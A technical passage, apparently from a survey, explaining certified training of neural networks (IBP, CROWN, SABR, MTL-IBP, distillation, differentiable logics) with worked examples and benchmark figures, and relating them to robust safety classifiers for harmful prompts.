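A verified loss below log 2, or about 0.693, means that *L* is positive and the box is proved. Unlike a pass/fail verdict, the loss also changes gradually on either side of that value. Tsay points out that IBP consists of linear operations and maxima with zero, just like an ordinary pass through a ReLU network, so standard software can differentiate it. At the kinks, where the derivative is undefined, the software uses one of the valid slopes.

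In the example, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the output weights and *b* the bias, which start at 1, −1 and 0.5. While *v*₁ stays positive and *v*₂ negative, the IBP bound is

*L* = 0.5*v*₁ + 1.5*v*₂ + *b*.

The bound's gradient is (0.5, 1.5, 1). Adding 0.2 times this gradient changes the weights to 1.1 and −0.7 and the bias to 0.7. The new bound is 0.55 − 1.05 + 0.7 = 0.2, which certifies the box. A gradient descent step on the verified loss goes in the same direction, scaled by 0.62. Real training would also update the hidden weights and, as with the linear head, include harmless examples.

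The step raised the true minimum by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and the IBP bound by 0.7. The gap between them shrank from 1 to 0.7 because it is proportional to the size of *v*₂, which the gradient pushed towards zero. Training on the bound therefore raises the score and makes the network easier to analyse with IBP.

Gowal and colleagues saw this on a larger scale when they checked trained networks with an exact solver. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. IBP certified 91.79% of the test images and the solver certified 91.95%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02% for changes of up to 2/255.

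Networks trained to be easy to analyse are less accurate, sometimes much less. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, ordinary training reached 51.16% clean accuracy. IBP training reached 15.96%, with 6.13% certified for changes of only 1/255. That was the first non-trivial certificate for ImageNet, but a safety classifier that lost so much accuracy would be useless.

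### CROWN and CROWN-IBP

A linear relaxation preserves some of the dependencies that IBP discards. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, whereas IBP keeps only an interval for each hidden unit. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses these lines separately for each neuron and also handles curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

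In the example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is always positive, so *h*₁ is already linear. The input to *h*₂ runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The ReLU is 0 at the left end and 1.5 at the right end, and it lies on or below the straight line between those two points:

*h*₂ ≤ 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.375.

The score subtracts *h*₂, so replacing *h*₂ with this upper line can only lower the result. Collecting terms gives

*f* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ + 0.125.

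The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0, where it equals 0.25. This proves the property for the original weights, with no training step. Part of the *x*₁ in *h*₁ cancels the *x*₁ in *h*₂, which IBP cannot do.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it replaces every ReLU with its lower line if the unit raises the score and with its upper line if the unit lowers it. It then substitutes in the previous layer's formula. The result is a lower bound on the score that is linear in the inputs, and the signs of its coefficients determine the worst corner, as they did for the linear head.

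Drawing the lines for a neuron requires limits on its input. CROWN finds these by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output and working backwards from it. For a network with *L* layers of *n* neurons, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this takes about *Ln* times as long as an ordinary pass. The paper therefore proposes CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and runs the backward calculation only once, from the output. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, and the backward calculation adds about one more for each output. A safety classifier has only one or two outputs, so CROWN-IBP should need little computation.

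Gowal and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on one graphics card. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training that used seven attack steps per example. It took two minutes with a linear relaxation method that used approximations to speed it up. That method bounds the score through the dual of a linear program, a related problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound.

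CROWN-IBP trains on a weighted average of its two bounds,

(1 − β)*L*_IBP + β*L*_CROWN-IBP.

An average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. Zhang and colleagues usually set β = 1 at the start of training, when the IBP bound is very loose, and then reduced it to 0. For small regions they kept it at 1. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, keeping it at 1 gave 53.97% certified accuracy, compared with 44.12% for Gowal's IBP network, and slightly higher clean accuracy (71.52% against 70.16%).

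IBP sometimes gives a better bound than CROWN. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST, again allowing changes of up to 0.3. IBP certified 89.32% of the test images and CROWN only 34.74%. One possible reason is that when a neuron's input is mostly positive, CROWN's lower line is the input itself, which can be negative, whereas IBP uses the fact that a ReLU never outputs less than 0. More generally, a network trained with one kind of bound adapts to it, and other kinds may work poorly on that network. A developer who trains with IBP should therefore include IBP in the final check, even if a supposedly stronger verifier is available. Looser bounds can even lead to better-trained networks, partly because they are easier to optimise.

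### Abstract interpretation

IBP and linear relaxation are both forms of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a description of a set of inputs. Each operation has a rule that turns a description of its possible inputs into one that covers all its possible outputs. If every rule is sound, the whole calculation is sound for any number of layers. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) introduced DiffAI, a system that makes these rules differentiable and trains networks on the resulting bounds. It offers several kinds of description that trade precision against speed. The simplest is a box, which amounts to IBP.

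A zonotope is a more precise description that records where each neuron's uncertainty comes from. In the example, one can write *x*₁ = 1 + 0.5*e*₁ and *x*₂ = 0.5 + 0.5*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ each vary between −1 and 1. Then

*h*₁ = 1.5 + 0.5*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂.

The second ReLU is not linear on this box, so it needs a new error term *e*₃. A common rule gives

*h*₂ = 0.5625 + 0.375*e*₁ − 0.375*e*₂ + 0.1875*e*₃.

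Subtracting and adding 0.5 gives

*f* = 1.4375 + 0.125*e*₁ + 0.875*e*₂ − 0.1875*e*₃,

whose lowest value is 0.25. Most of *e*₁ has cancelled, and the bound is the same as CROWN's. The cost is that every neuron carries one coefficient for each input dimension, plus one for each ReLU that might be either on or off. For a 4,096-dimensional activation vector, that means thousands of numbers per neuron, while IBP needs two.

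| Method | Bound before the training step | Bound after it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.2 | Two ordinary passes |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.25 | 0.725 | IBP plus one pass per output |
| CROWN | 0.25 | 0.725 | *Ln* ordinary passes |
| Zonotope | 0.25 | 0.725 | One coefficient per source of uncertainty, for each neuron |
| Exact minimum | 0.5 | 0.9 | Exponential in the worst case |

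CROWN and CROWN-IBP agree here only because the example has a single hidden layer, for which IBP's limits on the ReLU inputs are exact.

The programming view also makes it easier to train larger networks and state other objectives. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extends DiffAI to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, two deep image classifiers. It adds layers that adjust the precision of the description partway through the network, and a small language for writing objectives that combine verified losses with ordinary ones.

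### Growing the region during training

If training starts with the full region, the verified loss often gives a useless signal. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated that a layer with *n* inputs and the popular Xavier initialisation widens the intervals by a factor of √*n*/4 on average. With 1,024 inputs the factor is 8, so three such layers widen the intervals by a factor of about 500. The largest layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs and a factor of 45.

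With bounds this wide, training can reduce the loss most easily by switching neurons off. If the upper limit on a ReLU's input is below zero, its output is 0 throughout the region and adds no width. In the two-unit example, raising the bound means lowering the upper limit of *h*₂, and training can keep lowering it until the unit is dead. A dead unit passes no gradient, so the verified loss cannot reactivate it. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training tends to produce dead neurons, especially when the schedule is short, and that training can diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution.

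The usual remedy is to begin with a region of radius 0 and increase the radius gradually. At radius 0 the box is a single point, so the bound is exact and the verified loss equals the ordinary loss. In the example, a box of radius ρ around (1, 0.5) has an IBP bound of 1.5 − 4ρ and a true minimum of 1.5 − 2ρ. The original weights pass while ρ is below 0.375 and fail at the target of 0.5. If ρ grows slowly, the optimiser can adjust the weights while the bound is still fairly tight, before the slack dominates the loss.

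A second schedule controls how much the verified loss counts. Gowal and colleagues minimise

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss,

starting at κ = 1 and ending at 0.5. The final value is a way of choosing between clean and certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, a CROWN-IBP network that ended at 0.5 had 54.53% clean and 30.45% certified accuracy. With κ = 0 throughout, Zhang and colleagues obtained 45.98% and 33.06%.

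These schedules used to be long, with one CROWN-IBP network needing 900 epochs to reach the full radius and 2,000 in all. Shi and colleagues cut the total to 160 with a few changes. They chose initial weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/*n*, which makes the average widening factor exactly 1. They gave every layer batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs across a batch of examples. They also penalised bounds that widened and neurons that leaned too far towards being off. Certified accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 task was 34.97%, slightly better than with the long schedules. A developer who trains only a linear head on a frozen transformer can probably do without any of this, because the bound is exact and the problem is convex.

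### Reachable sets for controllers

A verified loss can express properties other than keeping a class label fixed. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, trained neural networks to steer simulated vehicles to a goal without hitting obstacles. Their method starts with a box of possible initial states. It uses CROWN to compute a box that contains every state the vehicle could be in one time step later, then repeats the calculation from that box. The limits of these boxes are differentiable with respect to the network's weights.

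The loss sums the distance from the centre of each box to the goal, terms that measure how far the boxes overlap the obstacles and the goal region, and a penalty on the volume of the boxes. The distance term is needed because the overlap between two boxes that don't touch is zero, and so is its gradient, so the overlap with the goal cannot guide a vehicle that is still far away.

In one test, a unicycle started within 0.1 of a known state and had to pass two obstacles. With a linear controller, none of the sampled paths hit an obstacle, but the bounding boxes overlapped obstacles, so CROWN could not prove that the route was safe. With a small neural network, the boxes stayed clear of both obstacles and reached the goal in 24 steps. In another test, the team changed only the weight on the volume term, raising it from 0.05 to 4. The boxes became much tighter, which made the controller easier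 to verify, and the vehicle behaved almost identically. Image classifiers usually lose more performance when they are trained to be easier to verify.

Tsay applies the same idea to networks that stand in for a complicated function in an optimisation problem. Penalising the width of the IBP intervals and related quantities in the training loss cut the time to solve these problems by up to four orders of magnitude.

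Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller to stay near its goal indefinitely by penalising changes in the box from one step to the next, beginning at step 22. After training, the box for step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22, which proves that a vehicle that enters the earlier box can never leave it. No number of simulated runs could prove this. But the loss terms are only penalties, and they acknowledge that a trained controller might still violate its specification. Even a successful proof applies only to the modelled vehicle.

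### Attention layers

In a transformer, a region around the token embeddings has to pass through every attention layer. Attention computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. When the input is a region, both the weights and the value vectors can vary.

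Suppose two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1. The first token's weight is lowest, at 0.12, when its score is −1 and the other's is 1, and highest, at 0.88, in the opposite case. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that these are the tightest limits on a weight that separate score intervals can give. Yet the scores often move together, because both depend on the same query vector. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, the difference between them is constant and so are the weights. The method therefore tracks the differences between scores, which gives tighter limits whenever the shared part cancels.

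Bounding each weight separately also loses precision. If both tokens have the value 1, the output must be 1, because the weights sum to 1, but separate limits on the two weights allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid this by minimising the weighted sum directly over the box of scores. They prove that the minimum is at a corner of the box. Once the tokens are sorted by value, the number of corners to check grows linearly with the number of tokens. On this example their bound would be exactly 1. Within a CROWN-style verifier, it certified more inputs for small attention models trained on images. They also prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any improvement has to use the correlations between scores or between scores and values.

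Other operations may contribute more to CROWN's looseness than softmax does, however. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) breaks the looseness down into errors from individual operations, counting softmax as one operation. For small regions, 79% to 92% of the total came from two other sources: the products of attention weights and values, and the curved activation function in the ordinary layers between attention layers. Improving the softmax bound alone would therefore leave most of that looseness in place.

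Exact solvers based on linear arithmetic cannot encode a standard transformer because, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains, linear arithmetic cannot represent the exponentials and divisions in softmax, or the division that layer normalisation uses to rescale activations. The paper's method instead uses CROWN to find a radius that is certainly safe and an attack to find one that certainly isn't. The true limit lies between the two, so the gap shows how much the CROWN radius might underestimate it.

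Tighter bounds for attention are too slow to compute in a training loop. *Conic Certification* gives times of 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per certified unit for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes of the lines. A semidefinite certificate, which requires solving a harder optimisation problem over matrices, took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. At 10 seconds each, computing one certificate for each of 10,000 training examples would take about 28 hours per epoch.

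## Tighter bounds, looser bounds and unsound training losses

Tighter bounds take longer to compute than IBP, and networks trained on them often end up with lower certified accuracy than networks trained on IBP. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) attributes the lower accuracy to the shape of the loss that each kind of bound produces. The best recent methods train on losses that are not valid upper bounds and leave the proof to a verifier that runs after training.

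### The tightness paradox

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations: IBP, hBox, CROWN, DeepZ, and CROWN-IBP with β held at 1. DeepZ is the zonotope rule from the two-unit example, and hBox improves on IBP by keeping exact dependencies for neurons that are on throughout the region. To measure tightness, they took an MNIST network with ordinary training, plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify as the region grew, and computed the area under the curve. After training a network with one relaxation, they certified it with the same one, which was usually the best choice.

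| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive to weights | Certified accuracy, MNIST (0.3) | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2% | Out of memory |

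IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. CROWN-IBP narrowly beat it in the other, with 41.1% against 40.4%.

hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it can certify every example that IBP can certify on the same network. If training always found the best possible weights, hBox would reach at least IBP's certified accuracy. Since it did worse, gradient descent must have found worse weights.

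### Jumps and sensitivity

One cause is that some bounds jump as the weights change. When a ReLU might be either on or off, CROWN bounds it from below with either zero or the ReLU's own input. It uses zero if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it. Consider the score ReLU(*x* + *w*) + 1, with *x* between −1 and 1. For every *w* up to 1, the true minimum and the IBP bound are both 1. CROWN also gives 1 while *w* is at or below 0. Just above 0, it switches to the ReLU's input and the bound becomes *w*, a drop from 1 to almost 0. At *w* = −0.1 the bound's gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't detect the drop ahead. In one experiment, optimising a CROWN bound crossed such a drop and ended at a lower value than IBP reached, although CROWN's bound was higher elsewhere along the same line.

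The other cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of δ. CROWN and DeepZ use lines whose slopes are ratios of earlier bounds. These ratios nest with each layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For three linear layers of *M* neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a worst-case degree of up to 6*M*², or 60,000 for 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

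Five relaxations are too few to separate these causes, because tightness, jumps and sensitivity all differ between them. A test with deliberately loosened versions of IBP is more convincing. One version widened every interval by 2 on each side before each ReLU and reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. Other versions widened the intervals by varying amounts of up to 2, which made them tighter but added jumps. With the fewest jumps, the tighter bounds raised certified accuracy to 78.3%. As jumps became more frequent at roughly the same tightness, it fell to 68.0%, 24.9% and then 11.3%, which is about what a network scores by giving the same answer for every digit.

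Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of the modified versions beat IBP. Removing one kind of jump often loosened the bound or introduced a different kind of jump.

Changing the optimiser has worked better. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to them, which turns a jump into a slope. In the example with the cliff at *w* = 0, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope at *w* = −0.1 from 0 to about −2.3, which moves *w* away from the drop. One version estimates this slope from loss values alone, while a much faster one uses the relaxation's gradients. With tight relaxations, these methods beat the previous best results on the same architecture in many settings. This supports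 the optimisation account and means the paradox depends on the training algorithm as well as the bounds.

Whether tighter bounds help also depends on the size of the region. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CROWN-IBP beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the weight β on CROWN-IBP's tighter bound, high final values worked best at 2/255 and values near zero worked best at 8/255.

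Tighter bounds are still better for checking a finished network. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied balls, which contain every point within a fixed straight-line distance of the input. Ordinary bound propagation computes its linear bounds over the smallest box around the ball. In *n* dimensions, that box's corners are √*n* times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 64 times for a 4,096-dimensional activation vector. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of images. Adding one parameter per layer to account for the ball's shape raised this to 63.5% and took 73 seconds per image.

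### Small boxes and weighted losses

In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) shrink the box to reduce the slack in the IBP loss. In the two-unit example, that loss was 0.974, while the true worst-case loss was 0.474. Their method, SABR, first runs an attack to find a high-loss point in the region. It then draws a small box around that point, with a radius that is a fraction λ of the full radius, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. Finally, it passes the box through the network with IBP and trains on the resulting loss.

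In the two-unit example, the region has radius 0.5 and an attack can reach the lowest score at (1, 0). With λ = 0.4, the small box runs from 0.8 to 1.2 on the first axis and from 0 to 0.4 on the second. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the score in this box and a loss of 0.644, which is still above the true worst-case loss but much closer to it than 0.974.

Shrinking the box tends to reduce the slack more than proportionally. In a trained network, most ReLUs are off for a typical input. A small box leaves them off, so they add no width, while a larger box lets some of their inputs rise above zero. Müller and colleagues prove that if ReLU inputs are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows faster than linearly with the input width.

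De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, get a similar effect from a weighted average. Their MTL-IBP method minimises

α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss,

where the adversarial loss is the ordinary loss at the point found by the attack. In the example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.524. Both methods reduce to adversarial training when their parameter is 0 and to IBP training when it is 1. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if a single parameter can move it continuously between these extremes. They tested two other expressive losses, which also matched or beat the best earlier results, so the ability to tune the mixture seems to matter more than the exact formula.

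De Palma and colleagues found that choosing α to bring the loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give better networks. The best α also depends on the verifier that will check the result. A more precise verifier can certify networks trained with a smaller α, which usually keep more clean accuracy.

### Why these losses are not guarantees

Unlike a verified loss, a SABR or MTL-IBP loss below log 2 (about 0.693) does not prove that the specification holds. Suppose the output bias in the two-unit example is −0.1 instead of 0.5. The score at (1, 0) is then −0.1, so the specification is false. If the attack misses this point and stops at (1, 1), SABR with λ = 0.4 gives a loss of 0.40 and MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives 0.26, both well below log 2. An attack would be unlikely to miss the point on such a small network, but attacks on large networks can miss counterexamples.

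An unsound training loss does no harm if a sound verifier checks the finished network. Müller et al. and De Palma et al. state that the SABR loss is not generally an upper bound, and report accuracies from separate verification. A developer who instead counted examples with a SABR loss below log 2 as "certified" would be claiming proofs they did not have.

Resistance to attacks can't replace the final check either. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks at radius 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but a complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. For most of the others, the verifier presumably ran out of time without finding a counterexample, so the network may be robust on more images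 than the verifier could certify.

The advantage of SABR and MTL-IBP also depends on a final check that takes a lot of compute. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone. SABR reached 46.29% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 50.09%, behind IBP at 53.21% and CROWN-IBP at 53.97%. The original papers reported about 63% for both SABR and MTL-IBP, using complete verifiers that split uncertain ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases and bound each case. The SABR and MTL-IBP networks had much higher clean accuracy, about 80% compared with 67%, but a developer without enough compute for complete verification would prove less about them.

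### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Most papers on certified training report one network per method. This makes comparisons unreliable, since one method may look better only because its developers gave more weight to certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues compared whole fronts instead. A front contains every configuration that no other tested configuration beats on clean or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other.

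They gave each method 300 tuning trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100, and let an optimiser choose the learning rate, schedules, region size and loss weights together. Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so the search used bounds that were quick to compute. They then checked a selection of the best networks with αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The paper lists two tuned configurations for each method, and the table below gives the one with higher certified accuracy.

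| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean / certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean / certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

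At the small radii, the newer methods are clearly better on both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy differs by less than one percentage point across all four methods, and IBP, the oldest, has the highest figure. Its lead over MTL-IBP is too small to be meaningful, because runs with different random seeds varied by up to about 0.5 points. At this radius, the newer methods mainly improve clean accuracy, by three or four points.

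Better tuning accounts for some of the progress that papers credited to new losses. The earlier benchmark CTBench reported 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, compared with 76.33% and 60.94% here. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP benefit from shifting gradually from the ordinary to the verified loss, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

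The figures in the table are somewhat too high because, as in many earlier papers, the settings in the main experiments were chosen by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning and the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse than its test-tuned counterpart, and the same was almost always true at 8/255. Part of the drop might come from having fewer images to train on, but choosing settings on the test set also inflates results. The equivalent mistake for a safety classifier would be to choose λ or α using the same harmful prompts that later appear in the safety report.

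Final verification also takes a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours in total. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged.

### Learning from empirically robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify but usually have better clean accuracy than certified ones. Two methods from 2026 use distillation, with an adversarially trained network as the teacher for the network to be certified.

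De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a student network to minimise both an expressive loss and the squared distance between its features and the teacher's, where features are the activations just before the last linear layer. IBP gives each student feature a lower and an upper limit over a whole region, and the limit farther from the teacher's value gives an upper bound on that feature's worst-case distance. CC-Dist mixes these limits with the student's features at the attack point, using the same α as the expressive loss.

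Averaged over six training runs, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not change significantly.

Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. It trains the student to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the unaltered one, and adds an ordinary IBP loss. The teacher's probability sets a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. If the teacher gives a prompt a 90% probability of being harmful, the distillation term is lowest when the student's raw score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest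 that this makes the loss smoother.

Training on attacked inputs is essential for transferring the teacher's robustness to the student. When Melis and colleagues trained a student to copy the teacher only on unaltered images, with no IBP term, its clean accuracy at 2/255 was 89.89%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 30.72%, against 72.41% for the teacher. A safety classifier that learned from a robust teacher only on ordinary prompts might likewise fail to acquire most of the teacher's robustness.

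AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When AD-CERT and CC-Dist were compared using the same teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.80%. De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.60%, so much of the gap probably comes from the tuning and the choice of teacher.

The benefit of a teacher is also hard to separate from the benefit of better tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT reached 28.19% certified accuracy, which Melis and colleagues present as the best result so far. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% with MTL-IBP and no teacher, at nearly the same clean accuracy. They tuned more extensively and used the test images to do so, which makes the comparison unfair to AD-CERT, but it still suggests trying distillation only after tuning a simpler method.

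### False alarms in a safety classifier

Even with a teacher, training for certification lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and the student 79.21%, so the error rate rose from 11% to 21%. At 8/255, it rose from 26% to 46%. These experiments include no comparable measurement for harmful prompts, so what follows is inferred from image results.

Nearly all requests to a safety classifier are harmless, so even a small rise in its false-alarm rate would deny help to many ordinary users. Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of queries in its month-long trial, or about 500 per million. If certified training raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, the classifier would block about 10,000 more harmless requests per million. An increase of that size would look small in any of the image experiments, but it would probably rule out deploying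 a safety classifier.

Certified training might reduce clean accuracy less for safety classifiers than for photograph classifiers. The developer may only need to certify regions around harmful prompts, which leaves the network freer elsewhere, and there are two classes instead of ten or 200. On MNIST, where the classes are easy to separate, AD-CERT's students had clean accuracy less than 0.6 points below their teachers'. But harmful and harmless prompts can be much closer together than handwritten digits. A question about which chemicals are dangerous to mix may come from a careful parent or from someone planning an attack, and raising the score throughout a region around the attacker's request could easily flag the parent's too.

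Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but fewer harmful regions would pass verification. A developer comparing training methods should therefore fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate on real traffic, then compare the share of harmful regions that each method can certify at that rate. Clean accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would understate the false-alarm problem. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts and misses no harmful ones would score 99% on such a test, but would block 20,000 of every million harmless requests in deployment.

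## Safety rules in logic as training losses

The losses described so far push a single score to the correct side of a threshold, but a safety rule can involve several scores. A guardrail might use one score for how malicious a request looks and another for whether to flag it. The rule would be that it must flag every malicious request. A differentiable logic translates such a rule into a loss that gradient descent can reduce. As with the SABR and MTL-IBP losses, training with this loss does not guarantee that the classifier follows the rule.

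### From a written rule to a number

The translation first turns each atom, a statement in the rule that contains no smaller statements, into a number, such as a score or the amount by which a score misses its threshold. The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" become functions of those numbers. "For all" becomes a search of the region for the input that gives the rule's highest loss.

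Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019) designed DL2, one of the first such logics for deep learning. Its atoms are comparisons between inputs, neuron activations and outputs. The comparison *x* ≤ *y* has the loss max(*x* − *y*, 0), which is zero if the comparison holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" adds the losses of its two parts, so the total is zero only if both are. "Or" multiplies them, so the product is zero if either is. DL2 handles "not" by reversing the comparisons inside it, turning "not *x* ≤ *y*" into *x* > *y*, rather than by giving it a function of its own.

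Fuzzy logics, which are much older, give every statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A network can train with 1 minus the truth value of the whole rule as its loss. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main translations in a common notation. In the table, *a* and *b* are losses for DL2 and truth values for the other logics.

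| Logic | Fully true | *a* and *b* | *a* or *b* | If *a* then *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | *a* + *b* | *ab* | max(*b* − *a*, 0) |
| Gödel | 1 | min(*a*, *b*) | max(*a*, *b*) | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b* |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0) | min(*a* + *b*, 1) | min(1 − *a* + *b*, 1) |
| Product | 1 | *ab* | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b*/*a* |

The original DL2 has no implication, and Affeldt and colleagues added the one shown in the table. Łukasiewicz and product logic also have a second "and" and "or", which are the minimum and maximum from Gödel logic. The table shows the versions people usually compare as training losses.

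To handle "for all", training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (highest rule loss found in the region).

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, search for that highest loss with projected gradient descent. The search moves the input in the direction that raises the rule's loss, puts it back inside the region if it has left, and repeats this 20 or 30 times from two or three starting points. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the worst input found. This is adversarial training with the rule's loss in place of the usual one. Flinkow and colleagues also reset λ during training to keep the rule's gradient half as long as the ordinary loss's gradient, so that a logic that produces large numbers doesn't dominate the training.

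### If the request is malicious, flag it

Suppose a request has a malicious score *m* of 0.8 and a flag score *f* of 0.6. Classical logic treats "if malicious, then flag" as "not malicious, or flag". If "not malicious" has the value 1 − *m*, each fuzzy logic's "or" gives a different value for the rule.

| Formula | "Or" taken from | Value | Slope in *f* | Slope in *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1 − *m* + *f*, 1) | Łukasiewicz | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
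| 1 − *m* + *mf* | Product | 0.68 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| max(1 − *m*, *f*) | Gödel | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

For Łukasiewicz logic, this is the same as its implication in the earlier table. Product logic's own implication is *f*/*m*, or 0.75, with slopes of 1.25 in *f* and about −0.94 in *m*. Gödel logic's own implication is 0.6, with the same slopes as the maximum.

The developer wants training to raise the flag score, but with the Łukasiewicz and product formulas, training can also improve the rule's value by lowering the malicious score. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the Łukasiewicz formula changes both scores to 0.7, which raises the rule's value to 1, or fully true. If the guardrail blocks requests with a flag score of at least 0.9, it still lets this one through, and half of the improvement came from lowering the malicious score. The product formula has the same problem to a lesser degree, since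 its slope in *m* is half as steep as its slope in *f*.

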